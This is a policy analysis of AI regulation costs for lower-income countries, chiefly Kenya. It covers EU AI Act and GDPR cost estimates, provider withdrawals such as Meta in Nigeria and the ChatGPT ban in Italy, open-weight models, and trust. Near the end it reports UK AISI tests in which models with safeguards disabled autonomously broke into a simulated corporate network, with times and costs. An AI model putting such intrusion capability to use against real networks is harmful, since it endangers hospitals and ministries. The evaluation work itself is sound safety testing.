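Suppose that complying with an AI law costs any supplier a fixed $20,000 a year. That comes to $100 per clinic for a software firm that serves 200 clinics, but only one cent per customer for a bank with 2 million customers. In the earlier example, the rural clinic was only $100 a year better off with the chatbot, so it would gain nothing from adopting if the software firm recovered the whole cost through its price. A start-up with 20 clinics would need $1,000 from each, which is more than the $600 that it charges for the chatbot. It would close, leaving clinics with fewer products to choose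 from, and the surviving suppliers could charge more because they would face less competition.

Human oversight costs about the same per patient in a large clinic as in a small one. If a nurse takes a minute to confirm each of 3,000 referrals a year, the clinic spends 50 hours, or $150 at $3 an hour. No supplier can do this work for the clinic, and a shared template won't shorten it much. The European Commission's 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act kept the requirement that deployers of high-risk systems assign oversight to people with the training, competence and support to do it. A rule could reduce the cost by requiring a nurse to check only cases where a mistake would be dangerous.

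### Safety that foreign customers have already paid for

Rules that richer jurisdictions impose on AI models cost importers little because the work of complying is the same however many countries use the model. The EU's AI Act requires companies to test and secure the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks. California has required large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, and New York will from January 2027. If these duties cost a company $50 million a year and it sells $20 billion of model access, they take up 0.25 percent of its revenue, or about 25 cents of the $100 a clinic might spend each year on model access for its chatbot.

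Customers the law doesn't cover can benefit too. According to the World Bank, some companies apply the strictest rule they face to their whole business, because running two compliance systems for one product costs more than running one. This part of the Brussels effect suits AI models well, because the model a company tests before release is the same one Kenyans will use. The World Bank also describes a California law that requires developers of generative AI to post information about the sources, ownership and intellectual property status of their training data on their websites, where a start-up in Nairobi can read it for free.

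Importers do not get all the benefits of foreign safety rules. Incident reports go to regulators in Brussels or Sacramento, and no law requires those regulators to share them with authorities in Nairobi. The American state laws cover only the largest developers, so a cheaper model from a smaller company may not have had the safety work those laws require. According to the World Bank, further training can remove a model's safeguards and make harmful output more likely, so a start-up that retrains a model to answer in Kikuyu may have to repeat some of the safety tests.

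Use-level obligations don't spill over in this way. A German hospital's assessment of a triage tool won't show whether a Kenyan nurse understands its warnings. The World Bank reports that successive versions of the same model can respond differently to the same question, and that small changes in wording can alter the answer, sometimes dramatically. It recommends checking each use with inputs as close as possible to local conditions. Somebody in the importing country has to pay for those checks, whereas repeating the developer's own tests would cost a great deal and probably reveal little.

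### What the EU's AI Act was expected to cost

The best-known estimates of compliance costs come from Renda and colleagues, who worked for the European Commission while it was drafting the EU AI Act. They listed the tasks needed for a hypothetical average AI system, worth €170,000, to meet five requirements covering training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. They estimated that these tasks would cost €29,277 a year, or 17 percent of the system's value.

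| Part of the yearly cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| 343 hours of office work at €32 an hour | €10,977 |
| A fifth of a full-time employee | €12,800 |
| Outside security tests and extra data | €5,500 |

Most of the experts at the project's workshop thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. A Kenyan firm would pay less for labour but perhaps not for security tests, which it may have to buy from abroad. If wages were 75 percent below the European figure and bought-in services cost the same, the total would be about €11,400, or 61 percent lower. This is only an illustration, since nobody has checked whether the tasks would take as long in Nairobi.

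Providers of high-risk systems also need a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for building and checking their products. Renda and colleagues estimated that a company of 100 people without one would pay €193,000 to €330,050 to set up the system and get one product approved, plus €71,400 a year to maintain the system. For smaller firms, they treated about half of most set-up costs and all of the yearly costs as fixed. The first row below applies their method to a firm of five.

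| Employees | Cost in the first year | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | €172,000–244,000 | €34,000–49,000 |
| 50 | €216,000–319,000 | €4,300–6,400 |
| 100 | €264,000–401,000 | €2,600–4,000 |

These figures come mainly from one medical software expert at Philips, although six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the workshop called them the most realistic. They also assume an outside audit. The Act as passed lets most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance, and firms with fewer than ten employees can use a simpler quality system. A five-person firm in Europe would therefore usually pay less than the table shows, unless its product counted as a medical device, as a triage chatbot might.

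The Center for Data Innovation (2021), a think tank critical of the Act, used the study to estimate that the Act would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion over five years. The economy-wide estimate made headlines and set off a public argument. The five-year figure is about 17 percent of €182 billion, the study's upper estimate of all AI investment in the EU from 2021 to 2025.

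CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the original study, rejected this use of its numbers in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). The study had assumed that only about 10 percent of AI systems would be high-risk and have to meet the five requirements, and the full 17 percent applied only to firms that did none of the required work already. With both adjustments, and with approval costs included, Renda and colleagues had estimated a cost of about €1.5 billion for 2025. CEPS added that the Center had counted whole sectors, such as education and health, as high-risk.

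The two sides also disagreed about whether to count the cost of quality management systems. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff left it out of their estimate because most companies making AI already had such a system, while Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's study, included it. CEPS makes the stronger case about Europe, even considering that it was defending its own work. But the assumptions that make its estimate low would not hold in Kenya. The rejected Kenyan bill classified AI largely by sector, as the Center had wrongly supposed the EU's Act did, and a Nairobi start-up is less likely than a German manufacturer to have a quality management system already. A law copied from Europe could therefore cost Kenyan firms more, relative to their size, than the original costs European ones.

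Later estimates are not much more reliable. The European Commission's 2025 paper repeats the original official estimate that providers of high-risk systems would pay at most €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification. It adds 34 percent for the lack of agreed technical standards, based on a survey of companies that had signed a voluntary pledge on AI. Many respondents couldn't give a figure. The Commission found no reliable evidence of compliance costs for several other changes it proposed.

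Industry estimates are higher. The Parliament Magazine's opinion article *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which still uses the disputed total, cites a study by the German AI Association, which represents companies that would have to pay. The study estimated yearly costs at €300,000, including more than €200,000 for certification.

Late guidance also raises costs. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that missing standards, authorities and compliance tools made the burden on businesses and public bodies heavier than expected. Kenya's bill would have created much the same danger by leaving the details of risk classification to later regulations. Some duties are still cheap, such as registering an AI system in the EU's public database, which the European Commission estimated takes about two and a half hours and costs about €100.

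### Small firms under Europe's privacy law

Those numbers are forecasts. Economists have had more time to study the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and applies to any firm that processes the personal data of people in the EU.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) follows 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. When the GDPR took effect, about a third of the apps disappeared and the rate of new launches fell by 47 percent. Many of the apps that were never launched would have been worth having, because nobody can tell in advance which will succeed. The number that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year of launch fell almost as much as the number launched. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run the law would cut the benefit to consumers by 32 percent.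 Apps also became less intrusive, though that partly continued an earlier trend.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) doubt that the law caused most of the disappearances. At about the same time, Google had begun removing old and low-quality apps on a scale not seen before in the store's ten years. The number of apps began falling sharply more than a month before the law took effect. Apple's store, which served Europeans under the same law, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the months after the law took effect, and had lost nearly as many before. Janßen and colleagues had concluded that the timing of Google's policy changes did not fit the disappearances, but Apple's figures are hard to explain if the law was the main cause.

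The Oxford criticism doesn't apply to a survey of 650 German app developers that Janßen and colleagues ran in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in 11 had decided not to launch an app they had already built. Administrative burdens were a challenge of complying for 85 percent, and not knowing the details of the law was one for 36 percent. The survey reached only developers who were still in business, so it may understate the losses, though some developers may have blamed the law for apps that were failing anyway. Even so, it is better evidence than the store totals that a data rule makes some small firms drop products.

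Across all kinds of firms, the cost looks much smaller. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, by Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, uses records from a global cloud-computing company. An earlier version found that EU firms cut data storage by 26 percent and data processing by 15 percent, relative to similar American firms. The latest version estimates that the GDPR acted like a 22 percent rise in the cost of data but raised total production costs by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent, because data is a small part of what most firms spend.

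These results can both be right. A furniture maker that keeps customer records hardly notices higher database costs, while a two-person app company that depends on targeted advertising may not survive them. AI rules would probably divide firms in the same way. Kenya's banks might hardly notice the cost of complying, while a start-up whose only product is a triage chatbot might not survive it.

### Foreign product standards

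Research on compliance costs in developing countries mostly concerns goods. In *The cost of compliance with product standards for firms in developing countries*, Maskus, Otsuki and Wilson used a World Bank survey of firms in 16 developing countries and found that a 1 percent increase in investment to meet the standards of the countries they exported to raises a firm's variable production costs by 0.06 to 0.13 percent. If that held for larger changes, doubling the investment would raise those costs by roughly 4 to 9 percent. Compliance therefore required extra labour and capital for each unit of output, on top of any one-off expense.

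Food exporters have sometimes faced large losses for a very small gain in safety. An older World Bank publication describes a European limit on aflatoxin, a substance in food that may cause liver cancer. The limit was stricter than international standards implied and would have prevented about 1.4 deaths a year per billion people. That is about one death every two years in the European Union, which then had about 375 million people. The Bank warned that the limit could substantially reduce cereal exports from developing countries to Europe.

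In these cases, exporters in poor countries paid to comply with a rich country's rules, whereas an importer of AI pays to comply with rules that its own government writes. The findings apply more directly to Kenya's hope of becoming a net exporter of AI, because a Nairobi start-up that sells hiring software in Germany will have to meet the EU's use-level requirements once they take effect. A Kenyan law compatible with the EU's would let it do some of the compliance work once for both markets. A start-up that sells only to Kenyan clinics would pay for that compatibility without benefiting from it.

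No one seems to have measured what complying with AI rules costs a firm in a low-income country. There appears to be no figure for Kenya, a richer country, either. Oraro & Company Advocates warn of the burden on small businesses there but do not estimate it. A rough estimate would not be hard to get. A ministry could ask a few dozen clinics, lenders and software firms to complete a draft impact assessment, record the hours and fees, and note which documents they requested from their suppliers and never received.

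## When providers withdraw or restrict their models

A clinic chain in Nairobi has to live with Kenyan law, but a foreign AI company can stop serving Kenya and lose very little. Serving a country pays when

*margin per user × number of users > fixed cost of complying there*

The margin is what the company keeps from each user after paying to run the model. Compliance costs that rise with the number of users reduce this margin, except for any part the company passes on through higher prices.

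Suppose a company would make a margin of $1 a year on each of 150,000 users in a country whose rules require $400,000 a year of legal work, testing and local representation. It would lose $250,000 a year, so it stays out. To break even, it would need 400,000 users or a margin of about $2.67 per user.

If five such countries each want their own file, the company would lose money in each one and serves none of them. If they accept one shared procedure, it spends $400,000 once, earns $750,000 and enters all five. At least three countries must take part for the company to cover the shared cost. Small national additions can undo the arrangement. If each country adds its own requirement that costs the company $75,000 a year, each country's contribution to the shared cost falls to $75,000. The total is then $375,000, which is less than the $400,000 needed, and all five lose the service.

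The poorest countries are the most likely to fall below the line. At the World Bank's estimated usage rates for April 2025, a low-income country of 20 million people, a quarter of them online, would have had about 35,000 ChatGPT users. A lower-middle-income country of 50 million, half of them online, would have had nearly 1.2 million. Use has grown since, but many of these users pay nothing, so a company may be serving them mainly in the hope of future income.

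A company already in the country can also stay and disobey the rule if it expects fines to cost less than compliance. Or it can threaten to leave, hoping the government will soften the rule, but the threat is believable only if leaving would cost the company less than obeying. Obeying in one country can lead to costs elsewhere, because other governments may then ask for the same thing.

### Meta in Nigeria

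Meta's dispute with Nigeria began over privacy, but the orders it resisted included an impact assessment of its algorithms and a form of prior approval, both common requirements in AI bills. Three regulators imposed penalties totaling about $290 million on Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, according to Techpoint Africa. That is nearly $5 for each of the 60 million Nigerians whose data was at issue.

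| Regulator | Penalty | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection commission (FCCPC) | $220 million, July 2024 | A tribunal upheld it in April 2025; Meta was negotiating a settlement in September 2026 |
| Data protection commission | $32.8 million, February 2025 | The commission settled in October 2025 and gave up all or most of the money |
| Advertising council | 60 billion naira (about $37.5 million) | A court struck it down in June 2026 |

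The consumer case followed a 38-month investigation. According to FCCPC (2025), the tribunal set aside one of the commission's orders and upheld nearly everything else. Dawn's *Facebook could be shut in Nigeria, Meta warns* (2025) reports that Meta then told a court it "may be forced to effectively shut down" Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria. The commission called this a pressure tactic, saying that Texas, India, South Korea, France and Australia had penalized Meta for similar breaches and that Meta had not threatened to leave any of them.

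A fine is a weak reason to leave, because a company owes it either way, although leaving may make it harder to collect. Meta was probably more worried about its future obligations. According to Techpoint Africa, the dispute stems from the data commission's demand that Meta obtain approval before sending any user's data out of the country, which Meta called impractical. A service that stores its data abroad can't run for long without such transfers, so refusing approval would have amounted to a ban.

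Meta stayed in Nigeria. The data commission signed a settlement with the company on 30 October 2025, and the court adopted it four days later. allAfrica's *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026), a Premium Times investigation, compares the settlement with the original orders. Meta promised to rely on "an appropriate lawful basis" for targeted advertising instead of express consent, and to provide "safeguards" for data transfers instead of seeking prior approval. The settlement dropped an order to stop collecting data about people who don't use Meta's services, and the only payment it required was the commission's legal fees. A commission spokesman told TheNigeriaLawyer that Meta had paid part of the fine and met the rest through joint initiatives. The two sides did launch a two-year data protection programme in June 2026, according to allAfrica's *NDPC,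 Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement* (2026).

The orders have changed little for users so far. A data protection lawyer told Premium Times that the privacy controls Nigerians see belong to Meta's worldwide system, shaped by stricter regulators such as Europe's. Meta may have won its concessions by threatening to leave, but the commission may also have feared losing in court. The advertising council did lose in court, because it had exceeded its powers and denied the company a fair hearing, as Business Hallmark's *Court voids ARCON's N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria* (2026) explains.

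A private lawsuit may achieve more than the data commission did. In September 2026 a Lagos judge rejected Meta's argument that its contract with users entitles it to profile them for advertising (Rijo, 2026, *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000*). The judge gave the company eight weeks to comply. The $100,000 award is trivial for Meta, but the ruling restores part of what the commission gave up in negotiation.

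### Grok and Worldcoin

Indonesia was the first country to block Grok over sexualized images, on 10 January 2026 (Nangoy, 2026). The Philippines blocked it from 16 to 21 January. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that the governments that blocked Grok said they would restore access once xAI and its social network X complied with local law.

The Philippine block seems to have worked. The Star's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026) says that xAI told the country's cybercrime centre that Grok would no longer manipulate content. Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026) reports that officials from several agencies assessed the system before restoring it. The cybercrime centre said it would keep monitoring the app, which was sensible because xAI might not keep its promise.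 The block doesn't deserve all the credit, because regulators across Europe and Asia were demanding similar changes. Their demands probably helped, since xAI could satisfy many governments with one repair to the image tool, much as a company could with a shared approval procedure. The block was also crude, because Filipinos who used Grok for homework or translation lost it for five days over one feature.

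Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scans people's irises to prove that they are human and pays them in cryptocurrency. Kenya suspended it in August 2023, and the High Court ordered it to stop processing new biometric data until the case ended, according to JURIST's *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (2023). In the final ruling on 5 May 2025, the judge found that Worldcoin had collected the data without a proper impact assessment and that paying people in cryptocurrency had invalidated their consent, as allAfrica's *Court Orders Worldcoin to Delete Kenyans' Biometric Data* reports. She ordered the project to delete the data and stop collecting more. Kenya's data protection commissioner later confirmed the deletion, according to Techpoint Africa.

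The Kenyan rule achieved its purpose, though slowly. The Katiba Institute, a lobby group, brought the petition, and the judge also quashed earlier official approvals that had let Worldcoin process personal data. Officials had evidently granted those approvals without much checking. Kenya could enforce the ban because Worldcoin needed scanning devices and willing people in Nairobi. A company that collects Kenyans' photographs from the internet, as Clearview did with Italians', would be much harder to stop.

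### What Italy lost in April 2023

On 31 March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator barred ChatGPT over its handling of personal data, and OpenAI blocked all Italian internet addresses. The regulator let the service return on 28 April, after talks and changes. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues explain that the ban works as a natural experiment because the regulator gave no warning and acted to protect privacy rather than in response to ChatGPT's economic effects. Researchers can therefore compare changes in Italy with those over the same days in countries that kept access, and attribute the difference to the ban.

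*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) tracks the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Italian output fell by about half over the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. Italians also searched more for VPNs and made more use of the Tor network, both of which can disguise a user's location.

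The 50 percent figure is a poor guide to the output lost in a longer ban. The same economists later studied more than 36,000 users in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) and found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more without ChatGPT, while experienced ones slowed down on routine tasks. *Beyond Code* (2025), which covers 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal, finds that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by 6.4 percent and that the ban initially cut it by 8.7 percent. Even if that drop had lasted all four weeks, Italian developers would have lost about 0.7 percent of a year's output.

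Bertomeu and colleagues looked at share prices instead. They concluded that the ban hurt firms' productivity and changed how investors behaved, according to a summary by Washington University in St. Louis. Share prices reflect any fear among investors that a ban will last, so they can overstate the damage from one that ended within a month.

Losing access today would probably cost a lower-income economy more than these figures suggest, because current models can finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, whereas ChatGPT in 2023 answered questions. Italian programmers could also get round the ban by using a VPN on their own computers, although many employers prohibit VPNs. A VPN would not help patients at a rural clinic whose triage chatbot stopped working because the model provider had closed the account of the start-up that runs it. On the other hand, few people in poor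 countries write code for a living, and a clinic that had used a tool for only a few months could go back to its old routine.

### Limits that begin abroad

Some restrictions come from the provider or its government, and a lower-income country cannot remove them by changing its own law. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the countries they serve. The clearest exclusions follow US sanctions, which cover North Korea, a low-income country. In September 2025, Anthropic announced that it would refuse to serve companies that are majority-owned from unsupported places such as China, wherever those companies operate. A Chinese-owned payments firm in Lagos could lose access even though Anthropic serves Nigeria.

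Identity and payment checks exclude people less deliberately, and a VPN doesn't help with either. Since 2025 OpenAI has asked some developers for a government identity document before giving them access to its most advanced models. Subscriptions usually require an international card, which not every firm can get.

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, in 2026 and restricted it to approved organizations. By November, organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply to use the latest version, while anyone in a supported country could use Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. A clinic loses nothing important under this arrangement, but the security team at a Kenyan bank might, because it defends the same kinds of software as an American bank and would have to persuade a company in San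 Francisco that it qualifies.

US export controls on advanced AI chips apply to some of the poorest countries. An October 2023 rule required a licence to ship the chips to countries under a US arms embargo, including Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Somalia, South Sudan and Sudan. Few companies would have built large data centres there anyway. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a broader rule that would have capped sales to most of the world, including Kenya, Nigeria and India, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May, before the caps took effect.

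Since 19 November 2026 the United States has also required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. If one of the three large data centres Kenya plans rented capacity to a Chinese laboratory, it might need American permission for its chips.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

A provider cannot withdraw a model that a start-up has already downloaded. The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading closed models. For a triage chatbot that lag may not matter much, because today's open models are probably better than the 2025 model Penda's clinics used in their trial. The lag matters more for long software projects, where each new generation of models can complete work the previous one could not. A downloaded Chinese model also sends no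 patient data to China, unlike a chatbot that a Chinese company runs on its own servers.

Running the model is expensive for a small firm. If a suitable server rents for $2 an hour, it costs $17,520 a year whether or not anyone uses it. That is $88 for each of 200 clinics, but $876 for each of 20, more than the $600 each pays for the whole chatbot. OpenAI's model cost Penda four cents a patient. At that price, the start-up would need about 438,000 patients a year before its own server became cheaper, assuming one server could handle them all. The start-up could instead pay a hosting company per question to run an open model. It would then depend on a foreign supplier again, but it could change hosts and keep the same model.

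The safety work is harder to replace. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests and correct a fault for every customer at once. The developer of a downloaded model can publish a better version but cannot recall the old one, so a clinic may go on using a faulty copy for years. Someone in Nairobi has to do the monitoring, and a law like Kenya's rejected bill would make the start-up responsible for it. If that work and the rest of its compliance cost $20,000 a year, the start-up's fixed costs, including the server, would come to about $188 a year for each of 200 clinics or $1,876 for each of 20. But the model stays the same until the start-up changes it, so a regulator's test results remain valid, as they do for a medicine.

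The share of notable new models that are open is falling, which the World Bank calls "a closing window". A smaller share does not necessarily mean fewer open models, and existing ones will keep working, but importers would fall further behind if the best developers stopped publishing theirs. Much now depends on a few Chinese companies, which could decide to stop. American policy could also slow them down. Moonshot, a leading Chinese laboratory, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times in November 2026.

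A government's bargaining position in a dispute with a foreign provider depends partly on how well its clinics and schools could manage without that provider's model. Before any dispute begins, a health ministry could test this cheaply by running its triage chatbot on an open-weight model in a few clinics for a week.

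## Harm, trust and whether safeguards raise adoption

A safety rule that raises prices or drives away a provider could still increase adoption if it persuades enough wary nurses, managers and officials to start using AI. The World Bank builds much of its case for regulation on this possibility. It argues that the benefits of AI arrive slowly because they depend on power, skills and institutions, while harm can spread as soon as a government connects a faulty system to an existing service. One visible disaster can destroy more trust than many successful projects have built, so people turn down later tools, even good ones. The Bank calls these lost benefits "missed uses". It adds that firms and public bodies hold back from using AI when they don't know how to measure its risks or who will be held responsible for them.

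Wiaterek and colleagues make the same argument for poorer countries, citing M-Pesa, whose institutional backing and security they say reassured customers. Wiaterek and Perlo (2025), in *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries*, add that people will trust AI only if its safeguards suit local conditions. Their paper is a two-page conference summary without data, written by two of the three Brookings authors, and it mostly restates the Brookings argument.

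M-Pesa supports a weaker claim, that sensible safeguards need not slow adoption. Customers in 2008 were mostly happy with the service, but few had any reason to know about the trust account. They may have trusted M-Pesa because transfers arrived and because they already bought phone credit from Safaricom.

Whether a rule raises adoption through trust by more than it slows it depends on how often failures would happen without the rule. Suppose the share of nurses willing to use a chatbot rises by 1 percentage point a month and falls by 15 points after each publicized failure. Suppose also that a rule halves the monthly gain by making the tool harder to get.

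| Situation | Failures | Change in willing nurses over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe tool, no rule | One a year | −15 points |
| Unsafe tool, with a rule that prevents four failures in five | One in five years | +15 points |
| Fairly safe tool, no rule | One in five years | +45 points |
| Fairly safe tool, with a rule that prevents every failure | None | +30 points |

The rule makes people more willing to use the unsafe tool but less willing to use the fairly safe one, even though it prevents every failure of the safer tool. The argument that safeguards raise adoption by building trust is therefore strongest for tools that fail often and in public.

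### What the surveys measured

The World Bank's main evidence on public trust is a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) says the interviews took place between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 46 percent of people were willing to trust AI systems. The World Bank reports that 70 percent thought AI needed more regulation, while The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* gives the same figure for people who thought AI needed regulation, a view that someone content with existing law could also hold. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) discloses that KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, helped fund the survey, though the university's researchers ran it independently.

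The survey also found that 66 percent of people used AI regularly. Even if everyone willing to trust AI was among them, at least 20 percent of people used it regularly without being willing to trust it. Two-thirds relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and 56 percent had made mistakes at work because of AI.

The World Bank reports that people in developing countries generally trust AI more than people in rich countries do. Wiaterek and colleagues attribute this to the benefits people can already see, which suggests that useful tools can build trust before any safety rule exists. Far fewer people use AI in the poorest countries, but low trust is a poor explanation because trust tends to be higher there.

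The greater danger there may be that people trust AI too much. In the Kenyan trial of a business assistant, weaker owners followed generic advice that didn't suit them. A safeguard that warned them when to doubt the assistant might have reduced their use of it and left them better off. Some good rules will therefore lower adoption, at least for a time, and a government that judges its rules only by the number of users would count those rules as failures.

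The evidence on officials comes from the World Bank's survey, in which 43 percent of lower-income governments said a lack of policies, guidelines or standards limited their own use of AI. The Bank sent the survey to authorities in 129 economies, and fewer than half answered the core questions. Governments that replied may be more interested in AI than those that didn't.

The officials were describing a lack of instructions rather than a lack of restrictions. Guidelines usually tell staff what information they may type into a chatbot and how to check its answers, and the Bank finds that such guidelines are rare in lower-income governments. The 43 percent figure therefore supports clear rules more than strict ones, and it does not show whether patients or shopkeepers would use AI more if their country had an AI law.

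The World Bank also lists cases in which people resisted AI after losing trust in it. Call-centre workers in the Philippines objected to software that monitored them and made their work more demanding. Uruguayans protested in 2023 against a water-intensive Google data centre planned during a drought. Testing a model for accuracy would not have settled either dispute, because they were about working conditions and water.

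A dispute in Chile shows how an enforceable rule can save a project. In February 2024 an environmental court revoked part of Google's permit for a $200 million data centre in a region that had been in drought for more than 15 years. Google withdrew its application that September and promised a new design cooled by air instead of water. The rule delayed the project, but it also gave residents a remedy short of stopping the data centre.

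### Use before and after a rule

Stated attitudes can't show whether safeguards raise adoption. That requires measuring use before and after a rule, and comparing the change with places that had no such rule. AI use has risen rapidly among Kenyan and Nigerian firms although neither country has a general AI law, so early uptake doesn't depend on one. This doesn't show how fast use would have grown under a good law, or whether firms will trust AI with loans and medical records as readily as they have with letters and advertisements.

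Rules for other products give some guidance. If Europe's privacy law reassured users, the gain was too small to make up for the apps that developers withdrew or never launched, though Google's removal of old apps makes the law's effect harder to isolate. WHO's prequalification of medicines, which let donors buy from cheaper manufacturers, is a better precedent for the trust argument. It worked by giving a few large buyers information they lacked, and patients did not need to know about it.

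A health ministry could run a similar experiment for AI by offering the same triage chatbot to 60 clinics and giving half of them, chosen at random, the results of an independent local test. The other half would have only the seller's claims. After three months, the ministry would compare how often nurses in each group used the chatbot and how often they overruled it. The World Bank recommends tracking such measures, which digital tools record as a by-product.

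Counting users would not be enough to measure adoption. At Penda's clinics, officers often ignored alerts that experts judged sound. If evidence of safety led officers to follow more of these alerts, useful adoption would rise even if the number of users did not. The trial could still be unreliable if nurses in the comparison clinics heard about the test results, or if the provider changed the model partway through.

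### Food cards in India and child benefits in the Netherlands

The trust argument mostly assumes that people who lose confidence in a system can stop using it, but people who depend on the state often can't. The widow who lost her subsidized grain because software mistook her late husband for someone else never chose to use the system. Her government had introduced it as fairer and more transparent than leaving the decision to officials.

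In India's best-known system of this kind, the state of Telangana matched records from several government databases to find families that seemed too well off for a food card. Matching is error-prone where many people share names and spellings vary. In 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to recheck about 1.9 million cancelled cards by visiting the families. The order did not ban the software.

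A food agency has little reason to find such errors. Suppose software removes 50,000 of a million households and one removal in ten is wrong. The agency's accounts show the grain it saved on all 50,000, including the 5,000 families who were entitled to it. Unless those families can complain to someone with the power to restore their cards, the errors are counted as savings and make the project look successful.

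The Dutch tax authority also pays childcare benefits. From 2013 it used software that learned from past cases to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and a foreign nationality could raise a parent's score. Officials examined the high-scoring applications by hand, but the software gave no reasons for its scores. Under the law as they applied it, officials could then reclaim a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, such as a missing signature. Many parents owed tens of thousands of euros they did not have.

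The World Bank puts the number of parents affected by false accusations at 26,000. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the state has since paid compensation. The software was only part of the cause, because harsh repayment rules and officials who dismissed parents' objections made each wrong accusation ruinous. The case is still a warning about human oversight, because a person reviewed the flagged files and that review protected very few families.

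The tax authority abandoned the scoring software, and the Dutch government later set up a public register of algorithms and gave the data protection authority a wider role in supervising them. Other Dutch agencies kept using automated selection. The agency that pays student grants used a risk profile to choose students for fraud checks until 2023, and the government apologized the next year because the checks had been discriminatory.

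These cases only partly support the claim that a scandal reduces later adoption. The Dutch scandal ended one system and led to closer supervision of others, but it did not stop agencies from using such tools. In Telangana, the court made the state check its work. People lost money and food in both places, while the agencies that caused the losses could keep using software. A right to notice and a hearing before a benefit stops would protect people better than waiting for public distrust to influence the agency. It might also slow the agency's adoption, but the added protection would justify the delay.

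### Attacks with models the importer never approved

An AI model that nobody in the country uses can also harm a clinic or ministry there. Cyberattacks are the clearest case, because an attacker needs only an internet connection and a capable model.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how well new AI models can break into computer networks. In April 2026 a model completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models had solved a much harder network by December. AISI spent five months building this network, Zero Energy, with a security firm and left no deliberate way in. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had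 to take control of the part that held the company's research.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models worked without human help and built or repaired their own tools when existing ones failed.

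Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and no security staff were watching the network. Some Windows protections were off because they didn't work well in the simulation, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But Zero Energy was small and tidy, with none of the old software that real organizations accumulate. A ministry with unpatched servers and no security staff might well be easier to enter.

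The World Bank reports that phishing and similar threats spread quickly in developing countries because of weak security, poor enforcement and corruption in buying technology. It also finds that governments at every income level already run computerized management systems, even where they hardly use AI. Refusing to adopt AI gives these governments little protection, because attackers can already reach their records.

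Wiaterek and colleagues report that a 2022 ransomware attack hit more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica and cost about 2.4 percent of the country's annual output. Costa Rica is richer than the countries discussed here, but in an economy of $100 billion, somewhat smaller than Kenya's, the same share would be $2.4 billion, twice the estimated cost of Kenya's AI strategy to 2030.

Cheap attacks also make poor victims more attractive. An attack pays when

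*chance of success × payment from the victim > cost of the attack*

If a break-in takes $20,000 worth of a skilled person's time and succeeds half the time, the attacker needs a victim who can pay more than $40,000. That rules out a district hospital that could raise only $5,000. At $168 an attempt and the same success rate, any victim able to pay more than $336 is worth attacking. Criminals have other costs, such as collecting the money, but a small hospital can no longer rely on its poverty to deter them.

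Attackers are already using AI to exploit ordinary weaknesses. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers run freely available hacking software on cheap open models, or on closed models reached through illegal resellers. The Centre says the weaknesses are not new, but that AI finds a forgotten password or an unprotected connection in minutes.

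### Why one country's rules cannot stop these attacks

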